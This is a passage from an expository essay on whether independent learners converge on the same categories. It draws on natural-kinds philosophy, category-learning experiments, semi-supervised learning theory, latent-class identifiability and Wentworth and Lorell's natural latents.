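MacLellan and colleagues built their assumptions into a version of Cobweb, Douglas Fisher's 1987 program. Cobweb places each new object in a tree of categories and can merge or split existing categories. Anderson's method assigns an object to the category most likely to have produced it, even if this makes the category a worse fit for earlier objects. Cobweb also takes the earlier objects into account. According to MacLellan and colleagues, the two methods reach similar groupings as the data grow but differ early in learning and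 wherever a category has few examples. Two reasonable learners in the same world could therefore disagree for some time.

In an older experiment by David Smith and Paul Minda, 16 people learned to sort 14 nonsense words into two categories over 560 trials. Most of the words resembled others in their category, but each category also had an exception that looked as though it belonged in the other. On average, people got the exceptions wrong until about halfway through.

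Cobweb can reproduce this pattern, but only for some values of a setting that controls how strongly it is biased, before training, toward evenly spread features. At low values it gets the exceptions right from the first stage of training. At a higher value it gets them wrong at first and right later, as people did, and at some values it is still wrong at the end. So two copies of the program trained on the same words can give different answers for the exceptions throughout the experiment if their settings differ, though their answers for the ordinary words match much sooner.

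The researchers also compared the models using results from Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer, whose volunteers learned to sort six simple shapes and then sorted those and six new ones. Cobweb's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.95 with people's confidence ratings, against 0.91 for Anderson's model. This difference is too small to decide between the theories, because there were only 12 shapes and the researchers chose a setting partly because it fitted the data. They have not yet tested the hierarchy and the mutual information separately, so the good fit could be due to either. In all these experiments, the experimenters made up the categories and told people the answers, so the results don't show whether people would have found the same groups by themselves.

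### Caterpillars and butterflies

The British philosopher John Dupré has argued for decades that there is usually no single best way to sort things. If he is right, it is harder to believe that natural kinds lead learners to the same categories. Botanists long put onions and garlic in the lily family for good reasons based on their flowers, while cooks have equally good reasons to keep them apart from lilies. On Dupré's view, both groupings can be real. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on natural kinds points out that if the world has more kinds than people have categories for, different communities may pick out different ones.

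Biologists do this within their own subject. Khalidi notes that they classify organisms by species but also by stage of life, and by whether they are predators or prey. These classifications cut across each other. Consider four insects from two species, the monarch and the cabbage white:

| | Has wings | Chews leaves | Hatched on milkweed | Carries milkweed toxins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch caterpillar | no | yes | yes | yes |
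| Monarch butterfly | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Cabbage white caterpillar | no | yes | no | no |
| Cabbage white butterfly | yes | no | no | no |

If Ada sorts these four insects by species and Ben sorts them by stage of life, each sort has a category utility of 0.5, the highest possible for this set. Keeping all four apart also scores 0.5. Ada and Ben both followed real clusters, but they agree on only two of the six pairs of insects. Two people who each divided the insects into two groups of two at random would agree on 3.3 pairs on average, so the corrected Rand index for Ada and Ben is −0.5.

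A small difference in what Ada and Ben notice can lead them to different categories. If Ada can also detect a gene that only monarchs have, her score for sorting by species rises to 0.75, while her score for sorting by stage stays at 0.5. If Ben instead notices that only the butterflies drink nectar, his score is 0.75 for sorting by stage and 0.5 for sorting by species.

Defenders of natural kinds can reply that both sorts are real. Khalidi holds that convenience affects which kinds people name, but not which kinds there are. That may be a good defence of natural kinds, but it doesn't explain how learners would reach the same categories, because Ada and Ben still disagree about which insects go together.

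Learners may arrive at the same categories because they share a purpose. A bird that wants to avoid a bitter meal has reason to sort its prey by species, and a gardener worried about her cabbages has reason to look for caterpillars. In *Natural Kinds*, Hacking (2007) follows Goodman in holding that some kinds are relevant to particular purposes, and that little more can be said in general. Laura Franklin-Hall instead builds agreement into her account, on which natural kinds are roughly the categories that would suit inquirers with a range of aims and abilities. But if two learners agree because they share a purpose, that purpose explains part of their agreement, and natural kinds explain only the rest.

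Learners can also keep more than one classification. Most people who know about monarchs also know about caterpillars, and can sort by either. Ada and Ben might then have the same set of categories and differ only in which one they use first. This is a weaker kind of convergence than always sorting the same way, but it would let each of them understand how the other was sorting. A single hierarchy like Cobweb's can't fully represent both classifications. If the tree divides insects first by species and then by stage, the caterpillars are on two different branches and "caterpillar" is not one of its categories.

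### Kinds that shade into one another

Even when everyone agrees on the purpose, there may be no sharp line between categories. Buckner's *Transitional Gradation in the Mind* uses the textbook example of gulls around the Arctic Circle. Seven populations form a chain in which neighbours can interbreed, but the gulls at the two ends look different and can't interbreed successfully. The chain could be divided into two species at any of six places, and Buckner argues that each choice would be arbitrary, even for someone who knew all the facts.

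Geneticists have since questioned whether these gulls form a ring, but the argument doesn't depend on the gulls, because no sharp boundary separates any species from its ancestors. Boyd thought a definition of species should leave some populations unclassified, since new species develop through intermediate populations and a definition precise enough to classify every one of them would obscure how evolution works.

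Learners are more likely to agree on categories when fewer things fall between those categories. If Ada cuts the chain of gulls after the third population and Ben cuts it after the fourth, they disagree about one population in seven. Had the middle populations died out, Ada and Ben would probably have cut in the same place. No chain of intermediate populations connects living tigers and lions, so learners can agree about nearly every animal they meet without agreeing on a precise boundary. Hubálek (2025) quotes a note in which Quine remarked that biological species are unusually clean-cut. Quine also wrote in the note that relative similarity is objective and natural kinds are not. If so, two learners could agree on which gulls are more alike and still have no reason to divide them at the same point.

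### Kinds without a mechanism

Another difficulty is that some of the best examples of natural kinds don't seem to have a mechanism of the sort Boyd describes. Every electron has the same mass, charge and spin, but physicists know of nothing inside an electron that keeps these together. Other kinds have too many mechanisms. Biologists distinguish females from males across the animal kingdom, but in humans the X and Y chromosomes mainly control the difference, while in many reptiles it depends on egg temperature. Khalidi also reports Marc Ereshefsky and Thomas Reydon's argument that biologists identify some kinds of gene by what they help to produce, and that different stretches of DNA can help to produce the same thing.

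Boyd later wrote that not all natural kinds are homeostatic clusters. Khalidi would still require causal links among a kind's properties, but not a mechanism that holds them together. In his view, a kind can also be natural if one property causes several others, or if two properties keep causing each other in a cycle.

The argument for convergence doesn't depend on a mechanism, since a learner only needs the properties to keep occurring together. Someone who sorts animals into females and males can predict which ones will lay eggs or bear young without knowing what made them female. The mechanism matters when learners go beyond the cases they know. A biologist who assumed that sex is determined in turtles the same way as in humans would make bad predictions about an unusually warm nest, because nest temperature determines sex in many turtles.

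### When several sorts are equally good

Natural kinds can explain a great deal of agreement even when there is no single best way to sort objects. Ten objects can be sorted into groups in 115,975 ways. Suppose the clusters among them make three of these sorts equally good and better than all the rest. Two learners who each pick one of the three at random will match a third of the time, far more often than if they picked at random from all 115,975. They will still disagree more often than they agree, and more evidence of the same kind won't help if all three sorts fit it equally well.

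Shared purposes and labels can narrow the choice further. If someone calls a monarch caterpillar a "dax" and then uses the same word for a monarch butterfly, a learner can no longer take it to mean caterpillars.

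## How can a few labelled examples be enough?

Suppose a learner hears "dax" applied to a monarch caterpillar and then to a monarch butterfly. These two examples settle what the word means only if the learner is considering very few meanings, such as a species and a stage of life. Children seem to be in a similar position when they learn words. Many need only a handful of examples of "cup" before they apply the word, mostly correctly, to cups they have never seen. One explanation is that they had mostly sorted objects into categories before they heard the word.

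### What one example has to settle

Suppose 16 toys are on the floor and a father calls some of them daxes. If the daxes could be any combination of the toys, there are 2^16, or 65,536, possible categories, and it takes 16 bits to pick out one of them. His daughter gets one bit each time he tells her whether a toy is a dax, so she would have to ask about all 16, leaving none for her to predict.

But perhaps she has already sorted the toys into four groups of four, and assumes that a new word names one of the groups. Now there are only four possible categories, and picking one takes 2 bits. If her father holds up a single toy and says "dax", she can find the other three herself. The remaining 14 bits came from her own sorting and her assumption about words.

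This works only if her father's category is one of her four groups. If he uses "dax" for the toys that need batteries and she sorted them by shape, she will learn the wrong category just as quickly. So learning quickly is not evidence by itself that two people's categories match. Children are usually right as well as fast, and we need to explain why, though toddlers often call cats and horses "dog" for a while.

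We also can't tell from the count how the child narrowed the possibilities. She may have formed the groups in advance, or she may have a general rule, such as "a word refers to things of the same shape", that she can apply to new toys. Either way, she had most of the information before she heard the labels.

### Groups without names

A child sees most dogs without hearing anyone name them. Semi-supervised learning is learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The learner uses the unlabelled examples to find which things cluster together, and the labels to learn what the clusters are called.

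If the learner already has the right clusters, it can name each one by a majority vote of the labels in it. Suppose each label is correct nine times out of ten. With one labelled example, the learner has a 10% chance of giving a cluster the wrong name. That risk falls to 2.8% with three examples, 0.9% with five and 0.3% with seven. The fall is exponential, with every two extra labels cutting the risk to about a third.

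Vittorio Castelli and Thomas Cover proved a more general result in 1995, which Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, survey along with later work. In their setting, each object comes from one of two groups. The learner knows exactly how the objects in each group vary, but not which group has which name. If the groups overlap, even a perfect learner will make some mistakes. The extra error beyond those mistakes falls at least as fast as, roughly,

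[2√(*p*(1 − *p*)) ∫ √(*f*₁(*x*) *f*₂(*x*)) d*x*]^*n*,

where *n* is the number of labelled examples, *p* is the share of objects in the first group, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the distributions of objects within the two groups. The integral measures overlap. It is 0 if no object could belong to both groups and 1 if the groups are indistinguishable. For two equally common groups with bell-shaped distributions whose centres are two standard deviations apart, the bracket is 0.61, so ten labelled examples bring the whole expression down to 0.007. Without such help, a learner's extra error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, which is still 0.32 after ten examples.

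The proof assumes that the groups are identifiable, meaning that the unlabelled objects determine everything about them except their names. It also assumes that the learner has seen infinitely many unlabelled objects. A year later, Castelli and Cover relaxed the second assumption for a learner that knows what each group looks like but not how common it is. According to *Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020), the exponential fall then holds if the number of unlabelled cases grows faster than *e*^*n*. When *n* is 10, *e*^*n* is already about 22,000, though a child who looks around all day may well see enough objects.

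The original argument also assumes only two groups. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) points out that it fails with more, because the learner has to match many names to many groups. Ten names can be matched to ten groups in about 3.6 million ways. If the labelled examples come at random from ten equally common groups, the learner needs about 29 on average before every group has one. A few examples may be enough to learn one category, but a whole vocabulary takes more unless a helpful speaker chooses what to name.

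In *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019) object to proofs that assume the learner knows the exact distribution of unlabelled cases. They show that if a problem can't be learned from labelled examples alone, no finite supply of unlabelled ones will make it learnable. They also find problems in which a finite supply speeds up learning, in one case from a 1/√*n* rate to an exponential one. In another, the learner benefits even though it can't work out the relevant features of the distribution. So two learners could both use unlabelled data to label new things well without either recovering the true groups.

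### When looking at more examples doesn't help

Clusters don't help a learner if the teacher's labels don't match them. If "dax" means a toy that an aunt bought in May, then however long the child studies the toys, the child will still need to ask about each one.

In 2008, Shai Ben-David and two colleagues considered what happens when we assume nothing about how labels relate to clusters and judge a learner by the hardest labelling it might face. They conjectured that even complete knowledge of the unlabelled cases would reduce the number of labelled examples needed by at most a constant factor, which depends on the kinds of rule the learner considers. They proved the conjecture for some simple rules, such as "everything above a certain size".

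Mey and Loog report that later work mostly supported them. Malte Darnstädt and colleagues proved a slightly weaker version for a broad range of rules, when the labels contain no mistakes. They also found an exception, an extremely rich set of rules where a learner can succeed only if it has unlabelled data. The constant factor can also be very large. But if every possible labelling of a finite set is allowed, as with the 65,536 categories of toys, unlabelled examples save essentially no labelling, a result close to the "no free lunch" theorems.

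Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues argue that, in general, unlabelled cases can help a learner when the category causes the features, but not when the features cause the category. An illness causes symptoms, for example, so patients with the same illness tend to have similar symptoms, and a doctor who studies thousands of undiagnosed patients may notice that they fall into clusters. In an exam, the cause runs the other way, because a student's mark determines whether she passes. A teacher who sees everybody's marks but no results can't tell whether the pass mark is 40 or 50.

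Boyd's natural kinds resemble illnesses in this respect. What makes an animal a tiger also helps cause its stripes and teeth, so someone who watches tigers without hearing the word still learns something about the category. This gives the natural-kinds view an advantage in explaining quick learning, but only for categories that work this way.

### Dalmatians and dogs

One labelled example isn't always enough even for a child with the right groups, because groups can contain other groups. For example, the 16 toys might form a tree that splits in two at each level, down to single toys. This tree has 31 groups. The toy the father holds up belongs to five of them, with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 members, so the child still has to choose between those five.

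In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), the psychologists Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that she uses the size of each group. Suppose "dalmatian" would cover 4 pictures in a set and "dog" would cover 40. If a speaker picks a picture at random from those the word covers, any particular dalmatian has a chance of 1 in 4 if the word means "dalmatian" and 1 in 40 if it means "dog". So one dalmatian favours the narrow meaning by 10 to 1. If the speaker picks three times and shows a dalmatian each time, the odds are 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000 to 1. In general,

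P(examples | meaning) = (1 / size of the category)^*n*,

provided that all *n* examples fit the meaning. If any doesn't, the probability is zero. This is the size principle.

The learner multiplies these odds by her initial preference. Suppose she starts out thinking a new word is 50 times as likely to mean "dog" as "dalmatian", because people talk about dogs more. After one dalmatian she should still prefer "dog" by 5 to 1, but after three she should prefer "dalmatian" by 20 to 1. Two more examples like the first can therefore change her mind, even though they fit both meanings.

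Xu and Tenenbaum tested this with adults and with three- and four-year-olds. They gave each learner one or three examples of an invented word, then asked which other objects it applied to. After seeing one dalmatian, adults often included other kinds of dog. After three dalmatians, they mostly kept to dalmatians. Children narrowed the word's meaning in the same way, though less sharply.

The narrowing should be weaker if the speaker doesn't choose the examples, and in another experiment Xu and Tenenbaum found that it was weaker when learners picked which objects to have named. The procedure matters too. John Spencer and colleagues reported in 2011 that the narrowing disappeared when people saw the examples one at a time. Molly Lewis and Michael Frank later ran 12 experiments with 600 people and found that it survived this change, but depended on whether the trials with one example came before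 or after those with three.

The size principle can't replace sorting the objects into groups beforehand. If every set of pictures were a possible meaning, the principle would favour the set of just the three dalmatians the learner has seen over the set of all four dalmatians by more than 2 to 1, and she would never apply the word to anything new. Xu and Tenenbaum avoided this by considering only the groups in a tree, which they built from people's ratings of how similar the objects were. They also gave a higher starting probability to groups that stand out from their neighbours in the tree. Two learners with the same tree and the same examples should reach the same meaning, but the model takes the tree as given.

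### Trays, shapes and marbles

In the 1970s, Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett had a nursery teacher ask three- and four-year-olds to fetch "the chromium tray", which was olive, and not another tray, whose colour she named with a familiar word. When the experimenters tested the children days later, many had learned something about the new word, though often only that it was a colour. Psychologists call this fast mapping.

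The children had help, because the teacher contrasted "chromium" with a colour word they knew. They also quickly learned only part of the word's meaning. A child may remember that "chromium" is a colour, or even which tray it was, without knowing where olive ends and brown begins. Two children can fast-map the same word and still disagree about many of the objects it might describe. Fast mapping is therefore better evidence that children make first guesses in the same way than that they agree on which objects belong to a category.

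The shape bias is one way children could learn a category from a few labelled examples. Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed young children an unfamiliar object, called it a "dax", and asked which other objects were daxes. The children tended to choose objects of the same shape, even when the size or material was different. This bias would help a child learn what cups and chairs are, but it would mislead them about sand, which can be any shape.

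If children are born with the shape bias, it could explain why they agree, but it would tell us nothing about their surroundings. There is evidence, however, that children learn it. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) cites work in which Smith and colleagues trained children in a laboratory, and those children then showed the bias earlier than children normally do. This raises the question of how anyone could learn something so general from particular objects.

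Kemp and colleagues take their answer from Nelson Goodman. Imagine a stack of bags of marbles. You empty several and find that some hold only black marbles and others only white. You then draw one black marble from a new bag. You can be fairly confident that the rest are black, because you have learned that each bag in this stack holds only one colour. Goodman called this kind of general belief about the bags an overhypothesis. If the earlier bags had been mixed, you could have inferred little from one black marble.

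In their model, a learner estimates two numbers from the earlier bags. One, β, is the average share of black marbles across the stack. The other, α, is close to 0 if each bag is nearly uniform and large if each bag is a mixture like the stack as a whole. After one black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next is black is

(αβ + 1) / (α + 1).

If half the marbles in the stack are black and α is 0.1, this is 0.95. If a quarter are black and α is 10, it is 0.32. A model that keeps α and β fixed, and learns only about each bag separately, makes the same prediction about a new bag in both cases.

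People reason in a similar way. In a 1983 study, Richard Nisbett and three colleagues asked volunteers to imagine visiting an island and meeting a brown, obese member of the Barratos tribe. The volunteers concluded that most Barratos were brown, but gave a much lower estimate of how many were obese. Many explained that members of a tribe share a skin colour but vary in weight. Kemp and colleagues use this study to test their model, which reaches the same conclusions after being given data on 20 tribes that are each uniform in colour and mixed in weight. One member of a new tribe is then almost as informative about colour as 20 would be.

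Kornblith's argument works only if the learner knows which properties vary within a kind. One way to learn this is through experience with other kinds. Someone who has met many kinds of animal could have worked out that animals of the same kind have the same organs but differ in weight.

Independent learners can also arrive at the same categories without starting with the same bias, if their surroundings teach it to them. A learner still needs some expectations about α and β to estimate them, and Kemp and colleagues suggest adding levels to the model until the top one is simple enough to be innate. Changes at that level made little difference to the pattern of their model's predictions. But the learners need to see similar examples. Two children in the same town do, because a child acquires much of her shape bias from objects that people made and words that people taught her. The children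 in Smith's study acquired theirs from categories that the experimenters chose.

### Labels that fit the groups and labels that don't

If people sort first and name afterwards, labels should matter little when the groups are obvious, and much more when they aren't. *From simple to complex categories* (Vong, 2018) reports an experiment with Amy Perfors and Dani Navarro that tested this on 504 people. Each person saw 16 rectangles, which differed in height and in the length of a grey bar inside, and sorted them into as many groups as they liked. The rectangles formed three well-separated clusters for some people, while for others the clusters were so close together that it was hard to see where one ended. Some people saw no labels and others saw three.

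Sixteen objects can be sorted in about 10.5 billion ways. The volunteers produced 216 arrangements, and most were close to one of three: three groups based on both features, two groups based on height, or two groups based on bar length. When the clusters were well separated, most people made three groups whatever the labels. They kept the third cluster separate even when none of its members had a label.

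The labels still had some effect on the details. Agreement between people, measured by the corrected Rand index, rose when there was one label for each cluster and fell when the labels didn't match the clusters. When the clusters were close together, people without labels split evenly between the three strategies, and two different sets of labels each made people agree more. One label per cluster moved most people to three groups, while the other set ruled out sorting by height and left people divided between the other two strategies.

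A version of Anderson's rational model, which treats the label as one more feature, predicted how many people would use each strategy (correlation 0.92). It did less well with the misleading labels, where it often kept sorting by height.

Other experiments that Vong reviews had mixed results. When a category depends on one feature, extra unlabelled examples can shift where people place its boundary. When it depends on two features together, people often ignore the unlabelled examples and rely on the labelled ones. So people don't always learn as they should according to semi-supervised theory, and the theory explains only some of their quick learning.

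*Lexical Consensus* (Vera, 2026) tested labels that cut across a learner's groups. The learners were simple programs that received pictures as encoded by DINOv2, a neural network that had already learned to place similar images near each other and didn't change during the experiment. Each program got five examples of each of three invented words and then had to name new pictures. Accuracy was 94% when each word stood for one ordinary category, such as frogs. When each word covered two categories, accuracy was 85% if the network placed them close together, 65% if they were a middle distance apart, and 53% if they were far apart.

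Vera describes the last figure as approaching chance, but guessing would give 33%, so the programs learned something even about words that joined distant groups. The best comparison is between 85% and 53%, since all those words covered two categories and differed only in how well the two fitted together.

The same network was used to measure which pairs were close and to supply the pictures' positions to the learners, so the result could be circular. Vera therefore ran a second experiment on 100 pairs of categories, using a separate measure of how closely the words for them are related in a dictionary-like database. Accuracy was about 88% for pairs the network placed close together and about 82% for the others, and it barely depended on whether the words were related.

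Several of the programs learned from different pictures and never exchanged information, yet they all gave the same name to 93% of new pictures. Letting them compare answers raised agreement to 98%. But they all used the same network, so they are a clear example of learners that agree because they share a similarity space. Replacing the network's output with random numbers reduced accuracy to 30%.

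### Weeds and pets

Some words that people learn easily don't name clusters of similar things. A weed is a plant growing where somebody doesn't want it. Mint is a herb in a pot but a weed when it comes up through the path. Many weeds grow fast and spread a lot of seed, so a child who learns the word from a dandelion and a thistle will make some good guesses, but she will go wrong about the mint if she looks only at the plant.

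"Weed" is like the pass mark in an exam. A plant is a weed because of where it grows and what the gardener wants, and being a weed doesn't give it a particular kind of leaf. So studying thousands of unlabelled plants won't reveal which ones a gardener will pull up. Yet most people learn the word from a few examples, or from one sentence of explanation, because they already know what it is to want some plants and not others.

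"Pet" works in a similar way. Suppose a child hears the word used for a dog, a cat and a goldfish. If all her candidate meanings come from a tree of animal kinds, the smallest one that fits is something like "animals with backbones", and she will expect people to call a tiger a pet. But suppose she also has the group of animals that live in people's homes. If 400 of her pictures show animals with backbones and 20 of those show animals in homes, the three examples favour the smaller group by 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000 to 1. If she already has that group, she can learn "pet" as quickly as "dalmatian".

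People can learn categories that cut across one another. In a later experiment, Vong and colleagues taught volunteers several names for each of eight drawings of bugs. In one version, the large categories contained the small ones, as "animal" contains "dog". In the other, the categories cut across one another, as "pet" cuts across "dog". Most people learned whichever system they were given, with no detectable difference in difficulty. But the volunteers trained with labels throughout, and the drawings had visible features that matched both systems, so the experiment doesn't show how people would learn a crosscutting category from two or three examples, or one that depends on something they can't see.

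A few examples are enough to teach people some categories that depend on human purposes, such as "weed" and "pet". The speed with which people learn a word is therefore weaker evidence that it names a natural kind. A visitor with no interest in gardens or companionship might learn "tiger" from a few examples but find "weed" and "pet" almost as arbitrary as "the toys my aunt bought in May".

### Shared structure or shared bias?

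Quick and accurate learning shows that the learner's groups are close to the speaker's, but not why they are close. Children could learn "grue" from one emerald if everyone in their community saw grue things as alike.

A language could also come to fit its learners. Words that children find hard to learn are more likely to drop out of use or change their meaning. After many generations, most of the surviving words might match the groups that children tend to form, wherever those groups come from. A child would then learn these words easily because she shares a bias with the children who learned them before her.

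We can partly separate the two explanations by keeping the learners the same and changing what they see. The rectangle experiment did this by randomly assigning volunteers to different sets of rectangles. Without any labels, people agreed much more when the clusters were well separated. Both groups had the same mixture of biases, so the difference came from the clusters. But the experimenters had adjusted the heights and bars to make both features equally noticeable to people, and clusters that people couldn't see would not have had this effect.

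## When does mathematics guarantee that two learners' categories match?

Volunteers sorted rectangles more similarly when the rectangles formed well-separated clusters, but an experiment like this can only show that people tend to agree. Mathematicians have tried to prove that learners must agree if they and their surroundings meet certain conditions. Some of these proofs are about learners' predictions and others are about the categories behind them, and learners can make the same predictions using different categories.

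### Learners who predict alike

In 1962, the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two learners who start with different opinions will come to make the same predictions, as long as their opinions are compatible. Both learners have to be Bayesian, meaning that they give probabilities to whatever they might observe and update them by the rules of probability. They also have to see the same observations. Ada's opinions are compatible with Ben's if she gives a probability above zero to every event to which he does, and he does the same for her. Each of them can then be certain that the largest value of

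|P_Ada(*E* | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) − P_Ben(*E* | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)|

will approach 0 as the number of observations *n* grows, where *E* can be any event, including one that depends on the whole future.

Ada and Ben each gave some probability to emeralds being green and some to their being grue, so their predictions would merge after 2036. The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, and in one version of the example Ben needed 316 emeralds. It also doesn't guarantee that predictions will merge if something happens that both learners had ruled out.

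Compatibility is a stronger condition than it looks. Suppose Ben is certain that a coin is fair, while Ada thinks every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After thousands of tosses of a fair coin, both will give the next toss about an even chance of landing heads. But Ben will still be certain that the share of heads will settle at exactly one half, while Ada will still give that claim zero probability, because one half is only one of infinitely many possible biases.

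Even if their predictions merge completely, Ada and Ben may have different categories. Suppose they study the beetles on an island, where 40% have stripes and hiss when touched, 40% have neither trait, 10% have stripes but don't hiss, and 10% hiss but have no stripes. Both suspect that stripes and hissing tend to go together because there are two hidden kinds of beetle. A beetle's hidden kind is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a learner posits to explain its observations.

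Ada and Ben both think the two kinds are equally common. Ada thinks all beetles of one kind have stripes and 80% of them hiss, while none of the other kind have stripes and 20% hiss. Ben thinks all beetles of one kind hiss and 80% of them have stripes, while none of the other kind hiss and 20% have stripes. Both accounts predict the same percentages for the four combinations of stripes and hissing. Yet Ada and Ben classify one beetle in five differently, because Ada goes by the stripes and Ben by the hiss.

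Cleo could even think the kinds differ in size. The percentages come out the same again if 40% of beetles belong to a kind in which all have stripes and 95% hiss, and the other 60% belong to a kind in which one in six has stripes and one in five hisses. Observing more beetles won't help anyone choose between the three accounts. Hidden kinds give a simple example of Quine's claim that rival theories can fit every possible observation, which is hard to illustrate with whole sciences.

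### Counting hidden classes

Each account of the beetles contains five unknown numbers: the share of beetles in the first kind, and the chances of stripes and of hissing in each kind. Only three of the four observed percentages are independent, since the four must add up to 100. With more unknowns than independent percentages, many accounts will fit, so the kinds are not identifiable from these two features, even if we ignore which kind is called the first.

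Suppose Ada and Ben also record whether each beetle comes out at night. An account now needs seven numbers, the original five plus the chance of coming out at night for each of the two kinds. The three features can combine in eight ways, which gives seven independent percentages to observe. Seven percentages are usually enough to determine the seven numbers, and therefore the kinds.

To see why, suppose that Ada's kinds are correct, and that 90% of her striped kind come out at night but only 10% of her other kind do. Among hissing beetles, the striped ones will then mostly come out at night and the others mostly won't. Ben can't explain this, because he put all the hissing beetles in one kind and assumed that features vary independently within a kind. He has to give up his kinds, and Ada's are the only pair that fits all the percentages.

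In the 1970s, Joseph Kruskal proved a general theorem about problems like this one. For each feature, draw up a table with one row for each class, listing the chance of each value of the feature in that class. Let *I* be the largest number such that any *I* rows of the table are linearly independent, which means that you can't produce one of them by adding up multiples of the others. With three features and *r* classes, the observations fix the classes, apart from their names, if

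*I*₁ + *I*₂ + *I*₃ ≥ 2*r* + 2.

The two rows of each beetle table differ, so every *I* is 2 and the sum is 6, exactly what two classes require. If both kinds were equally likely to come out at night, the rows of that feature's table would be identical, its *I* would be 1, and the sum would fall to 5. Ada and Ben would again have only two useful features, because the third would not help them distinguish the kinds.

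Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) show in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* that such failures have measure zero, so anyone who picked the probabilities at random would almost certainly avoid them. They also extend the theorem to more than three features by dividing the features into three groups and treating each group as a single feature with many values. If every feature is a yes-or-no question, 2⌈log₂ *r*⌉ + 1 features are enough to identify *r* classes, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,000 classes, this comes to 21 features. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers, so two groups of ten can each tell all the classes apart, and the one remaining feature forms the third group.

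Counting parameters is not always a reliable way to tell whether only one account fits the data. Allman and colleagues cite an example by the statistician Leo Goodman with three classes and four yes-or-no features. The model has 14 unknown numbers, fewer than the 15 independent percentages in the data. But as the 14 numbers vary, the percentages vary in only 13 independent ways, so infinitely many accounts fit the same data.

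Some proofs about learning from few labels assume that groups are identifiable, and the theorem gives conditions under which they are. But it also makes strong assumptions. The learners must know the number of classes and the exact distribution of observations, which they can't learn exactly from a finite number of beetles. If Ben could have four kinds instead of two, he could keep his line between hissing and silent beetles and divide each side by stripes. Allman and colleagues don't address how to find the number of classes.

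The features must also vary independently within each class, as Anderson assumed in his rational analysis. Real kinds often violate this condition. For example, larger tigers tend to have larger teeth, so a learner that required independence would have to split tigers by size. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) shows that weaker assumptions sometimes suffice. If the classes are diverse enough, hidden concepts can be identified from the observations without assuming what type of concepts they are or how they produce what the learner sees.

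### A latent that two parts of the world share

Kruskal's theorem applies only if both learners explain their observations with the same kind of model. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask what Ada can be sure of when she doesn't know what kind of model Ben uses. They assume that Ada and Ben are Bayesian learners who agree on the probability of everything they might observe in two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each has a latent variable that explains how the parts are related. Ada wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Ben's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

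The answer depends on two conditions. The first is mediation. A latent Λ mediates between the parts if they are independent once its value is known:

P(*x*₁, *x*₂ | λ) = P(*x*₁ | λ) P(*x*₂ | λ).

The other condition, redundancy, requires that a learner can work out the latent from either part alone. In symbols, Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

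Goodman's bags of marbles are a simple example. Suppose every bag in a stack holds marbles of a single colour, and each marble has its own pattern of scratches. You draw two marbles from one bag. The bag's colour is redundant, because you can learn it from either marble. It also mediates, because once you know that the bag is black, you can learn nothing about one marble from the scratches on the other. So the bag's colour is a natural latent for the two marbles.

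Ben's latent might instead be the bag's colour together with the scratches on the first marble. This also mediates, though the scratches have nothing to do with the second marble. Ada can recover her latent from Ben's because his includes the colour, but Ben can't recover his from hers because the colour doesn't reveal the scratches.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. The argument for the exact case is short. Once the value of Ben's mediating latent is fixed, the two parts are independent, so anything you work out from *X*₁ is independent of anything you work out from *X*₂. But Ada's redundant latent comes out the same from both. Two quantities can be independent and always equal only if neither varies. If each were "black" half the time and "white" half the time, independently, they would differ in half of all cases. Therefore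 Ada's latent has only one possible value for each value of Ben's.

So if Ada's latent is natural, it is a function of any mediating latent Ben might have. If Ben's latent is also natural, each latent is a function of the other, and the two differ only in how the learners label the values.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that no other latent gives Ada this guarantee. Ben could use *X*₁ itself as his latent. It mediates trivially, because once you know *X*₁, you can't learn anything more about it from *X*₂. He could also use *X*₂. If Ada's latent has to be a function of whatever Ben uses, it must be a function of *X*₁ alone and also of *X*₂ alone, which is what redundancy means. With the beetles, Ada's kinds were just the stripes and Ben's were just the hissing. Neither could recover the other's kinds, because you can't be sure of one trait from the other.

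### Gas and coins

Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a closed container. The temperature is nearly redundant across two small regions some distance apart, since you could estimate it accurately from the molecules in either one. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 25 million billion molecules, and their speeds would be enough to calculate the temperature to within a few millionths of a degree. The temperature also nearly mediates between the regions, because collisions scramble the molecules' motion so thoroughly that, once you know the temperature, the position and speed of each molecule in one region would be almost no help in predicting those in the other.

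A physicist who had never heard of temperature might explain the link between the two regions with some other quantity, such as the average energy of a molecule. If that quantity accounts for the whole link, it must determine the temperature, at least approximately. This may help explain why some scientific concepts survive a change of theory. If the old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly and used a natural latent, any new theory that fully explains the link between those parts will contain enough information to recover that latent.

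Most natural latents are approximate in practice, so the size of the error matters. Wentworth and Lorell calculate it for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol tosses the coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority is nearly redundant, since it is usually the same in both batches.

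Someone who has seen only the second batch will have, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. For comparison, the toss of a fair coin has 1 bit. Most of the 0.058 comes from coins with a bias within about three percentage points of one half, which make up roughly 6% of the possibilities. For approximate latents, the theorem becomes

H(redundant latent | mediating latent) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

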